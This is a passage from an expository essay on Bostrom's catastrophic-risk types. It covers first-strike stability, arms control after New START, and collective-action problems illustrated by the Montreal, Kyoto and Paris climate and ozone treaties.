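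Powerful actors might also strike first for gain rather than out of fear. Bostrom imagines that new manufacturing or energy technology could make physical resources more valuable, so that conquest became profitable again. If striking first were worth +5, an actor would gain by attacking even a rival that was certain to stay peaceful. Reassurance would not prevent the attack, so the rival would need a way to make attacking harmful to the attacker.

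### How mutual fear grows

The model so far treats p as fixed, but each government's fear depends on the other's. If one side thinks its rival is frightened, it has more reason to expect an attack, and the rival can follow the same reasoning. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined whether this "multiplier" effect could trap two rational players who both understood their predicament. He compared their situation to that of a householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but either might shoot for fear that the other is about to.

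A simple version of the multiplier needs only two numbers. Suppose each government sees a 2 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Neither knows exactly how much fear it would take to make the other strike, so it assumes that each percentage point of fear on the other side adds m points to the danger. The total chance that each side fears, in per cent, is then:

p = 2 + m × p, which gives p = 2 / (1 − m)

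If m is 0.5, the total is 4 per cent, below the 10 per cent threshold. If m is 0.9, the total is 20 per cent, and both sides have reason to attack even though each began with a slight suspicion. If m is 1 or more, fear keeps growing until one side strikes. With assured retaliation, a fear of 20 per cent would still be far below the 90 per cent threshold. Assured retaliation should also reduce m, because a frightened rival has less to gain from attacking.

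A security dilemma exists when one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. "Safe first strike" meets both conditions, because the same missile can start a war or answer an attack.

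### Making retaliation certain

A second-strike force consists of weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Nuclear strategists widely believe that relations between the superpowers became more stable by the mid-1960s, once both had reasonably secure second-strike forces. Before then, according to Bostrom, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis. Each way of protecting the weapons had drawbacks.

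| Force | Why an attacker cannot easily destroy it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | They hide in the ocean | Leaders may struggle to reach a submerged crew |
| Missiles in hardened silos | Only a very close hit destroys one | They cannot move, which tempts leaders to fire on a warning |
| Bombers on airborne alert | They are already in the air | Crashes, high costs and possible unauthorized attacks |
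| Mobile launchers | They can move and hide | They are harder to guard than a fixed base |

Airborne alert had the clearest record of accidents. The United States kept some nuclear bombers in the air during the 1960s so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. One collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Each carried four hydrogen bombs. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but none caused a nuclear explosion. The United States ended the alert flights in 1968.

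If leaders think they must use their silo-based missiles or lose them, they have only minutes to judge a warning. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded data from a training exercise. Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. A large silo force can also frighten the other side because, as Bostrom points out, enough missiles to guarantee one country's retaliation may be enough to destroy its rival's weapons in a first strike.

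Submarine commanders avoid much of this pressure because they can wait. The Soviet Union gained some of the same advantage on land in 1985, when it deployed long-range missiles on road-mobile launchers. That was late in the Cold War, and crews of mobile missiles have to move nuclear weapons around the country and stay in contact with their leaders.

Protective technology is often the best answer to a small-group risk, but it can increase the danger when powerful actors gain by striking first. A missile defence that can stop 50 warheads is almost useless against an attack by 1,000. But if its owner strikes first and leaves the rival with only 50, the defence might stop them all. A rival can therefore see the defence as preparation for an attack. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's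 proposed missile defence, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts.

### Could better sensors find the hidden weapons?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making second-strike forces less secure. More accurate missiles can destroy silos that once had a good chance of surviving, and better sensors can help find mobile launchers and submarines. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make these easier to find by searching images and sonar recordings faster than people can. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation warned in 2018 that AI could destabilize deterrence if governments merely believed it could find their weapons.

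An attack would still be dangerous for the attacker even if it could find most of its rival's weapons. Suppose the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher. If the rival has 10 launchers, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 100 launchers, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent, and on average five would survive. Five nuclear missiles could kill millions of people. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation, and the rival can add decoys, jam sensors or change its patrols.

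This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent, which may be too optimistic because one breakthrough in submarine detection could expose an entire fleet. A small arsenal is in more danger than a large one, so the result may differ even between countries that face the same sensors.

The more immediate danger is that governments afraid of losing their weapons might build more, keep them on higher alert or let lower-ranking commanders fire them. Each of these could make an accidental war more likely, even if no sensor ever found a submarine. Better sensing could also reduce the danger by helping officers recognize false alarms. Whether AI makes a first strike more likely therefore depends partly on whether it improves faster at finding weapons or at helping officers recognize false alarms.

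### Four kinds of restraint

Governments have tried four broad responses to the danger of a first strike. Each affects a different part of the model.

| Response | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the payoffs | Raises the level of fear at which striking makes sense | New technology exposes the protected weapons |
| Better information and crisis communication | Lowers unjustified fear | A government lies, or stops talking during a quarrel |
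| Verified arms limits | Removes dangerous weapons and makes forces more predictable | The limits favour an attacker, or a party lets them lapse |
| An enforced ban | Takes away the means to strike | States will not give up control, or somebody rebuilds in secret |

Changing the payoffs does not require trust. Each side can protect its own weapons, and its rival only needs to see that an attack would be disastrous. But this approach leaves both sides able to destroy each other, so it cannot protect them from an accident or from a leader who misjudges the danger.

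### False alarms and crisis communication

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined an operator who mistakes an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for a plane. More money can reduce both errors, but for a given system, stricter rules against one usually make the other more common.

The political situation also affects how far leaders should trust an alarm. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real preparations for an attack and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days when no attack is being prepared. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 on an ordinary day, an alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the daily chance to 1 in 10,000, the same alarm has about a 50 per cent chance of being real. A government with vulnerable weapons that would strike first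 if the chance of attack exceeded 10 per cent would therefore wait on an ordinary day but strike during the crisis, whereas it would wait in both cases if it were sure it could retaliate after an attack.

Enemies therefore have a common interest in preventing false alarms. In a 1960 essay, reprinted in *Daedalus* in 2005, Schelling called for military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely or less destructive. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. The agreement does not limit their arsenals. It was still in force in October 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*.

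Communication can correct a mistake, but it cannot prove good intentions, because a government planning a surprise attack would also claim to be peaceful. Channels also tend to close when relations worsen, so they may be unavailable in a crisis, when the parties need them most. The United States broke off a dialogue on strategic stability with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. China declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States after a meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes both episodes.

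### When fewer weapons are safer

It seems obvious that cutting the number of weapons reduces the danger, but Schelling showed that it can do the reverse. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. The number an attacker must fire rises quickly with the size of the defender's force:

| Defender's missiles | Missiles aimed at each | Attacking missiles needed to leave 100 |
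|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 |
| 800 | 3 | 2,400 |

If a treaty allowed each side 200 missiles, either would have barely enough for a disarming attack. With a limit of 800, an attacker would have only a third of the missiles it needed.

The calculation changes again if one missile can carry many warheads. If each side has 200 missiles with ten warheads each, an attacker could aim three warheads at every enemy missile by using only 60 of its own. About 25 enemy missiles would survive. A treaty therefore has to consider the kind of weapon as well as the number. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based long-range missiles, but it never entered into force.

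Arms treaties have nevertheless accompanied large reductions. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole category of American and Soviet missiles, and START I in 1991 required major cuts in long-range weapons. The world's arsenals had peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The United States, Russia and China now hold about 11,000 together, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). The end of the Cold War also contributed by removing much of the reason to keep so many weapons, but the treaties made the cuts easier to check and therefore less risky for each side.

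### US–Russian limits after New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, as NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires* (2026) reports. It also provided for 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* But inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty had lost much of its value as a source of information before its limits expired.

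New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States apparently never replied before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it badly negotiated and said he wanted a modernized replacement. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) confirms that neither country then had any legally binding limit on deploying strategic weapons.

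*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks continued. But when a journalist asked the White House press secretary about a temporary agreement to keep the limits, she answered "Not to my knowledge" (TWZ, *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, 2026). Even if the deal existed, its six months would have ended in August. By October, Kommersant reported that the two countries had no formal treaty, no tacit arrangement and no negotiations on new limits.

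On 19 November, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, in the first summit of all three leaders. They repeated the 1985 statement and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism between the three countries. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association, and *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) adds that it set no deadline or format for negotiations. As of December 2026, the United States and Russia have some risk-reduction agreements and a promise to talk, but no binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons.

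Both countries still have missile submarines, so the loss of limits does not by itself make a first strike safe. The more likely harm is gradual. NTI warns that without shared information and a regular channel for dialogue, each side may plan for the worst case. In the model, the lack of information raises m, because a government that knows less about its rival's weapons will react more strongly to signs of danger.

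China is the main obstacle to a replacement. The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement, but China has rejected three-way negotiations since 2019. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China has long wanted the other two to make large cuts first. Xi's statement before the summit did not repeat that condition, but one omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

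A three-way treaty is also harder to design. Two rivals can agree to have equal numbers of weapons, but if each of three governments wants as many as the other two combined, no numbers above zero can satisfy them all. They would have to settle for each having enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike, which does not require equality. China instead proposes that the powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. That could calm fears if they also changed how they deploy their forces, but a promise alone is hard to check.

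### The Baruch Plan and an enforced ban

Bostrom argues that effective global governance would make the solution simple. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then inspect states as closely as necessary to stop any from rebuilding. It might keep some weapons itself to deter states from trying. He estimates that getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons during the Cold War could also have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

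The United States proposed something close to this in June 1946, when it was the only nuclear power. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and have the right to inspect. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could use its veto in the Security Council to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

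The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before a system of control. The United States would then have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. But the American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

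This failure is discouraging because the conditions were in some ways favourable. Only one country had the bomb, few bombs existed, and the destruction of Hiroshima was recent. But the plan favoured the country that proposed it, and Stalin already wanted a bomb. One failed negotiation cannot show whether a better offer would have succeeded.

A ban also becomes harder to verify as the number of weapons approaches zero. Ten hidden warheads make little difference when two countries have 1,000 each, but they could let one government threaten all the others if no one else had any. Trump remarked before the Shenzhen summit that a country needs only "about ten" warheads. Fear that a rival was secretly rebuilding could start a race in which the first to finish would have a strong reason to strike before the other caught up. Inspectors would have to find very small violations, and the authority would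 have to act on them quickly, even against a great power.

### Did the world survive the Cold War by luck?

How urgent these remedies are depends partly on how close the superpowers came to war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy thought the odds of the Soviet Union going to war were "between one out of three and even", according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. People who think luck helped prevent war argue that a different officer or president might have made the wrong choice.

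The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that people with such fears underestimated how cautious nuclear weapons make leaders. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that leaders avoid wars in which they could lose their cities, and that a fairly small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack if some of it can survive. John Mueller, another political scientist, argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers had little wish to repeat the Second World War and would probably have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons.

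The near misses fit both views. A false alarm shows that one safeguard failed, but the absence of war shows that another worked. Petrov's judgement was one safeguard, and his superiors might also have doubted the report. Kennedy's odds were his impression of a single crisis, not a measurement. But Waltz and Mueller cannot rely on the lack of a nuclear war alone, because moderate risks could have produced the same record. Over the 77 years since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would be as follows, if the risk were the same every year:

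| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 10 per cent |

The record makes a constant annual risk of nuclear war of 3 per cent look unlikely, but it barely distinguishes 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent. Over the next century, an annual risk of 0.1 per cent would mean about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 1 per cent would mean about a 63 per cent chance.

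Waltz and Mueller also disagree about what would happen in a "safe first strike" scenario. If Waltz is right that the fear of retaliation keeps the peace, a technology that removed retaliation would be extremely dangerous. If Mueller is right that leaders do not want a major war in any case, peace might survive even without it. Relying on that possibility would be poor policy, because governments could test it only by giving up their protection. Bostrom's argument does not depend on how likely nuclear war was during the Cold War, because a safe first strike would have made it more likely in any case.

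### Why friendlier relations help

Changing people's motives does little against small-group risk, because one remaining attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. It can do much more against powerful-actor risk, because only a few governments have the necessary weapons and their hostility is concentrated in a few relationships. Bostrom observes that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Britain and France could each devastate the other with nuclear weapons, but neither plans its defence around that possibility.

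In the model, a modest improvement can matter. With a starting fear of 2 per cent and m at 0.9, the total was 20 per cent. Halving the starting fear to 1 per cent cuts the total to 10 per cent. If trust also lowers m to 0.5, the total falls to 2 per cent, well below the point at which even vulnerable governments would strike.

Governments are also easier to influence than unknown attackers. They can be identified, they have diplomats and something to lose, and one leader's change of policy can affect a whole arsenal. Reagan and Gorbachev moved from open hostility to major arms treaties within a few years. But a new leader or a war can undo that progress just as fast, while missiles and submarines last for decades. Governments therefore have reason, while relations are good, to put in place limits, inspections and secure forces that can still restrain them if relations worsen.

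## Stopping harm that adds up from many small acts

Better relations between a few governments can greatly reduce the danger of a first strike. A many-actor risk (Type-2b) is harder to reduce in this way, because the harm comes from billions of people, firms and farms.

### "Worse global warming"

Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. A first strike happens only if a government orders it, but this warming can result from the combined emissions of many people and countries, and none of them can prevent it alone. If one driver sold her car, or one small country closed all its power stations, the planet would heat up almost as much.

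Bostrom describes other ways global warming could have been worse. Fossil fuels might have been more plentiful and clean energy harder to develop. Greenhouse gases might have built up with little visible harm and then heated the planet abruptly, so that people discovered the danger after causing most of it. He thinks that even then, warming might threaten civilization only if nobody could cool the planet artificially.

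In a note, he concedes that such a sensitive climate would probably have kept civilization from arising. During the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, the air held around 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a little over three doublings of the level when he wrote, about 410. If each doubling warmed the planet by 15 degrees, the Cambrian would have been about 50 degrees hotter than today, other things being equal, and complex life could hardly have evolved.

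A more plausible version involves a gas that hardly exists in nature. Bostrom suggests chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They are powerful greenhouse gases and also destroy ozone. He imagines that industry had found far more uses for them and that their effect on the climate had been dramatic but delayed. Life's survival through earlier changes in the air would then have been no evidence that CFCs were safe.

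### A saving of one per cent

Bostrom imagines an act that almost anybody can do and that saves each person who does it a fraction of their annual income. If half of humanity does it, the combined harm devastates civilization. Few people would bother if the saving were zero, but more would give in as it rose. He thinks that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income, which is under $200 for somebody who earns $20,000 a year, might be enough to tempt half the world.

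His evidence is how little most people give to global charities. But he notes that people may sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good, so the real threshold could be considerably higher.

Suppose at least half of people will do a harmful act if it saves them more than 1 per cent of their income, and a vast moral campaign raises that threshold to 2 per cent. The campaign prevents the disaster only if the act saves people between 1 and 2 per cent. Most people would have refused a smaller saving even without the campaign, and at least half will still do the act for a larger one.

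The size of this band depends on what future technologies might offer. Suppose the saving is equally likely to fall in each power of ten between 0.01 and 100 per cent of income, so that it has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding 1 per cent. The band from 1 to 2 per cent covers log₁₀(2)/4 of the range, or about 7.5 per cent, so doubling the threshold lowers the chance of devastation only from 50 to 42.5 per cent. If the range were 0.1 to 10 per cent, the chance would fall by 15 percentage points, to 35 per cent. Both ranges are invented, but most of the risk remains under each.

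Bostrom suggests that greater altruism could help indirectly, because slightly kinder people might support stronger government. A well-enforced law can stop people from doing something harmful even when it would save them 10 per cent of their income.

### Why nobody stops first

The general condition behind these cases is that each actor keeps the whole gain and bears a tiny share of the harm. Suppose an act gains one person b and does total harm H, which falls evenly on n people. The person's own share of the harm is H/n. Self-interest favours the act, but everybody loses if everybody does it, whenever:

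H/n < b < H

If an act saves someone $100 and does $1,000 of harm spread over eight billion people, that person's share of the harm is about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. If everybody does it, each person gains $100 and suffers $1,000 in harm. The temptation to act this way is stronger when the harm comes later. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), people alive today would bear the first costs of protecting the ozone layer and the climate, while future generations stand to lose a great deal without that protection.

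Countries face the same temptation on a larger scale. Suppose a country suffers 10 per cent of the world's climate damage and can spend $50 on a cut in emissions that prevents $200 of damage worldwide. It avoids only $20 of that damage itself, so it does better by letting others make the cuts, which is called free-riding. It would make the same cut if it cost less than $20, so self-interest leads countries to make some cuts, but too few.

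The economist Scott Barrett (1999) compares such problems to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He warns that states with no authority above them may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all.

The early history of climate policy supports this. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes how a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. No country was responsible for meeting the target, and by 2004 emissions had risen 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut their own emissions by 20 per cent, but none did.

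Free-riding would be less tempting if everyone knew how much pollution would cause a catastrophe. If the world were just below that level, any country that polluted more would ruin itself along with everybody else. Barrett points out that each country would then have its own reason to hold back, but he does not think climate damage takes this form. Some of Bostrom's imagined disasters might, which would make them easier for governments to prevent than real climate change. But governments would need to know roughly where the limit is. If it could lie anywhere in a wide range, each country's pollution would only slightly raise the chance of crossing it, and free-riding would be tempting again. In the version with delayed warming, nobody would see the limit until it was too late.

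### How the Montreal Protocol enforced itself

The most successful treaty against this kind of harm is the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries negotiated in 1987 to limit CFCs and similar chemicals, the same ones discussed in Bostrom's note. These chemicals destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

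Barrett argues that the treaty worked because it made joining and complying more attractive than free-riding. It banned members from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. It limited each member's consumption as well as its production, so a country could not close its factories and import the same chemicals. These rules reduced "leakage", the movement of a polluting industry to countries without limits.

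Poorer countries got more time but had to reach the same final limits. From 1990 a fund paid their compliance costs, and by July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion. India had planned to make more CFCs and at first resisted joining the treaty. It joined in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and the fund promised payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

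A model with invented numbers shows how the trade threat and the fund worked together. Suppose a country would lose 10 if it could not trade these goods at all, and joining the treaty would cost it 4. If members make up 20 per cent of the market, staying out costs the country only 2, so it does not join. Once members make up more than 40 per cent, joining costs less than staying out. If the fund pays half the cost of joining, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. Each new member raises the cost of staying out for the rest, so a treaty that attracts enough countries early can draw in almost all the others.

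The members never had to impose the trade ban. Barrett thinks other countries believed the threat because carrying it out would have benefited the members, by stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Every country has now ratified the protocol.

The atmosphere recovers slowly because the chemicals last for decades. Steinbrecht (2026) reports that their concentrations have been falling since about 2000. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO)'s *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that they have fallen by about a third over Antarctica, relative to levels before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 assessment, which WMO/UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone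 Depletion* (2026) is meant to update.

### From Kyoto to Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average for 2008 to 2012. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, make them comply, and require deep cuts, all at once. Kyoto did none of these. The United States never ratified it, developing countries had no limits, and Russia received more emission rights than it needed. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 30 per cent above that target, and in 2011 Canada announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

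The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty was weak because each country had to impose it on itself. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could refuse to accept the next period's limit unless that limit was loosened by at least 130 tonnes, which would cancel the penalty. Other members could also bar an offender from trading emission rights, but barring a large seller would raise prices for buyers, who might then oppose the punishment.

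Trade treaties are easier to enforce because a country harmed by a violation can punish the offender directly. In 2003 the European Union responded to illegal American tariffs on steel by preparing tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own pledge and set no penalty for missing it. This made the agreement easy to join but gave countries little new reason to act. Shortly before signing, India announced plans to double its coal production. Barrett told Inside Climate News that the rest of the world "pretty much shrugged its shoulders".

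| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cut | All members, with more time for poorer ones | Industrialized members | Each member according to its own pledge |
| How long limits last | Permanently | 2008 to 2012 at first | Until the next pledge |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade with members | None | None |
| Help for poorer members | A fund that pays the costs of complying | Payments for individual projects | Climate finance from richer countries |

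Expected warming has nevertheless fallen since 2015. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement that year, the world was heading for about 4 degrees, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projects 2.8 degrees on current policies and 2.3 to 2.5 if countries keep their pledges. Cheaper clean energy presumably accounts for part of the drop, so it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed.

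Countries may well break their pledges. Only seven members of the G20 group of major economies are likely to meet their 2030 targets with existing policies, and nine will probably fall short, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025) reports that emissions cuts in other countries will probably outweigh the effect of recent US policy reversals.

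Total carbon dioxide emissions are still rising. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but that deforestation and other changes in land use will push the total up to 43.3 billion tonnes, from 42.8 billion in 2025. The fall in fossil emissions would be the first since 2020 and is partly due to the war in Iran, which made oil expensive. Researchers expect a rebound when the oil shock ends, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Diário de Notícias' *Emissões de combustíveis fósseis deverão cair em 2026* (2026) gives projected falls of 1.5 per cent in the European Union, 1.3 in the United States and 0.9 in China, and a rise of 4.4 per cent in India.

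### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

Barrett's account may give the design of the Montreal Protocol too much credit. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, which draws on Sunstein, points out that the danger was easy to explain, substitutes for CFCs were available, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Some influential countries would have gained even if they had acted alone. In terms of the formula, their share of the harm was greater than the cost of preventing it, so they had no reason to free-ride.

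Barrett accepts much of this. He adds that the companies that made CFCs were in the best position to sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the old one. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace, and gradual warming may benefit some countries. But easy conditions do not explain why India, which had wanted to expand production, changed course when the treaty changed its incentives. The treaty's design probably mattered most for countries like India. If they had stayed out, production could have moved there instead of stopping.

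The protocol has also reduced greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a 2007 study estimating that it had already cut them by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. He suggested taking industrial gases out of the general climate negotiations and controlling them through a treaty like Montreal. Countries did this for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in the protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment. WMO reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment and that it should avoid up to 0.5 degrees of warming by the end of the century. This is good evidence that the design works, though these gases are easier to replace than coal or oil.

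The lesson is harder to apply when the harmful product is also essential, as antibiotics are. Each patient or farmer who uses an antibiotic benefits from it but adds slightly to the number of resistant bacteria. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) uses the protocol as a guide for slowing antibiotic resistance and credits the protocol's success to fairness, flexibility and accountability. Those principles could help, but nobody wants to phase out antibiotics, so governments would have to separate necessary from unnecessary use, which is much harder than banning a chemical.

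### Making the harmful act less attractive

Cheaper substitutes are the best response where they exist, because people choose them even in countries that reject every treaty. In Bostrom's example, a good enough substitute reduces X to zero for everyone. The Global Carbon Project reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in global energy demand. Other sources meet the remaining third, so clean energy has slowed the growth of emissions but does not yet guarantee a lasting fall. Governments can speed up the shift to substitutes by paying for research, but they may free-ride on each other's research.

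A tax on a harmful act can take away the gain from it, and it lets each person find the cheapest way to cut back. But a country that taxes its own industry may lose business to one that doesn't, which is why Sweden gave energy-intensive firms relief from its carbon tax. Payments for cutting pollution can also backfire. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could meet their targets by paying for cuts in poor ones. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from destroying a waste gas, HFC-23, as from selling the refrigerant whose manufacture produced it, so they had a reason to make more refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate that the same cuts could have been made for less than €100 million, saving €4.6 billion.

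Technical standards can work where limits on pollution fail. Governments first met in 1926 to stop ships dumping oil at sea, but for half a century their agreements either never took effect or made little difference. In the 1970s they turned to rules about equipment, such as separate tanks for oil and ballast water, which took effect in 1983 and worked well. An inspector can check a ship's tanks in port, but it is hard to catch a crew dumping oil in the open ocean. Standards also spread when ports adopt them, because a ship that doesn't comply has fewer places to go. They are less useful when the harm comes from thousands of different activities.

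Trade penalties address free-riding directly. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club, whose members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders could not get. The European Union has adopted a narrower measure, a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, including steel, aluminium and cement. Such charges reduce leakage but are hard to calculate, because identical pieces of metal can come from factories with very different sources of electricity.

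Broad penalties also risk a trade war, especially if poorer countries think the treaty behind them is unfair. Barrett would therefore apply penalties to one industry at a time and help poorer countries meet the standard. He considered aluminium the best candidate because 12 countries made 82 per cent of it. Penalties would do little about power stations that serve only their own country, because electricity rarely crosses borders.

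The order in which countries use rewards and penalties may matter too. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds in a mathematical model that rewards work best while few are cooperating, and that penalties become useful later. Governments would struggle to follow this plan because punishment is hard to arrange in climate agreements. A compulsory agreement enforced by a global authority would stop free-riding, but governments would have to give up the freedom to refuse.

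### When punishment afterwards is enough

If a country agrees to ban a harmful act, its police usually don't have to stop every offence. Bostrom notes that emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, so authorities can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. In his income example, if a law cut the share of people who did the act to 5 per cent, the harm would be a tenth of what would devastate civilization. Enforcement would have to be much stricter for a pathogen that can kill billions after one release, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

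Punishment is also a better deterrent here, because most offenders want money or convenience. If the act saves 1 per cent of income and one offender in ten gets caught, a fine of more than 10 per cent of income means the act loses money on average, so deterrence does not require a camera in every home.

A violation of the Montreal Protocol shows how this can work. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. The violation lasted for years but did not stop the ozone layer's recovery. But a government has to be willing to act, and better policing does not help with a state that never agreed to the rule.

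If harm is delayed, punishing people only after it appears can be useless. When a gas does most of its damage before anyone can see the harm, governments must enforce limits on it before then. They can still punish each offence after it happens, as long as they don't wait for the disaster to begin.

Bostrom's clearest exception is the "runaway mob", which kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, so even peaceful people join to save their lives. If the mob starts with 100 members and doubles every day, it has about 100,000 after ten days. A police force that can control a crowd of 1,000 has just over three days to act. The threat of a later trial doesn't deter people who would be killed immediately for refusing to join.

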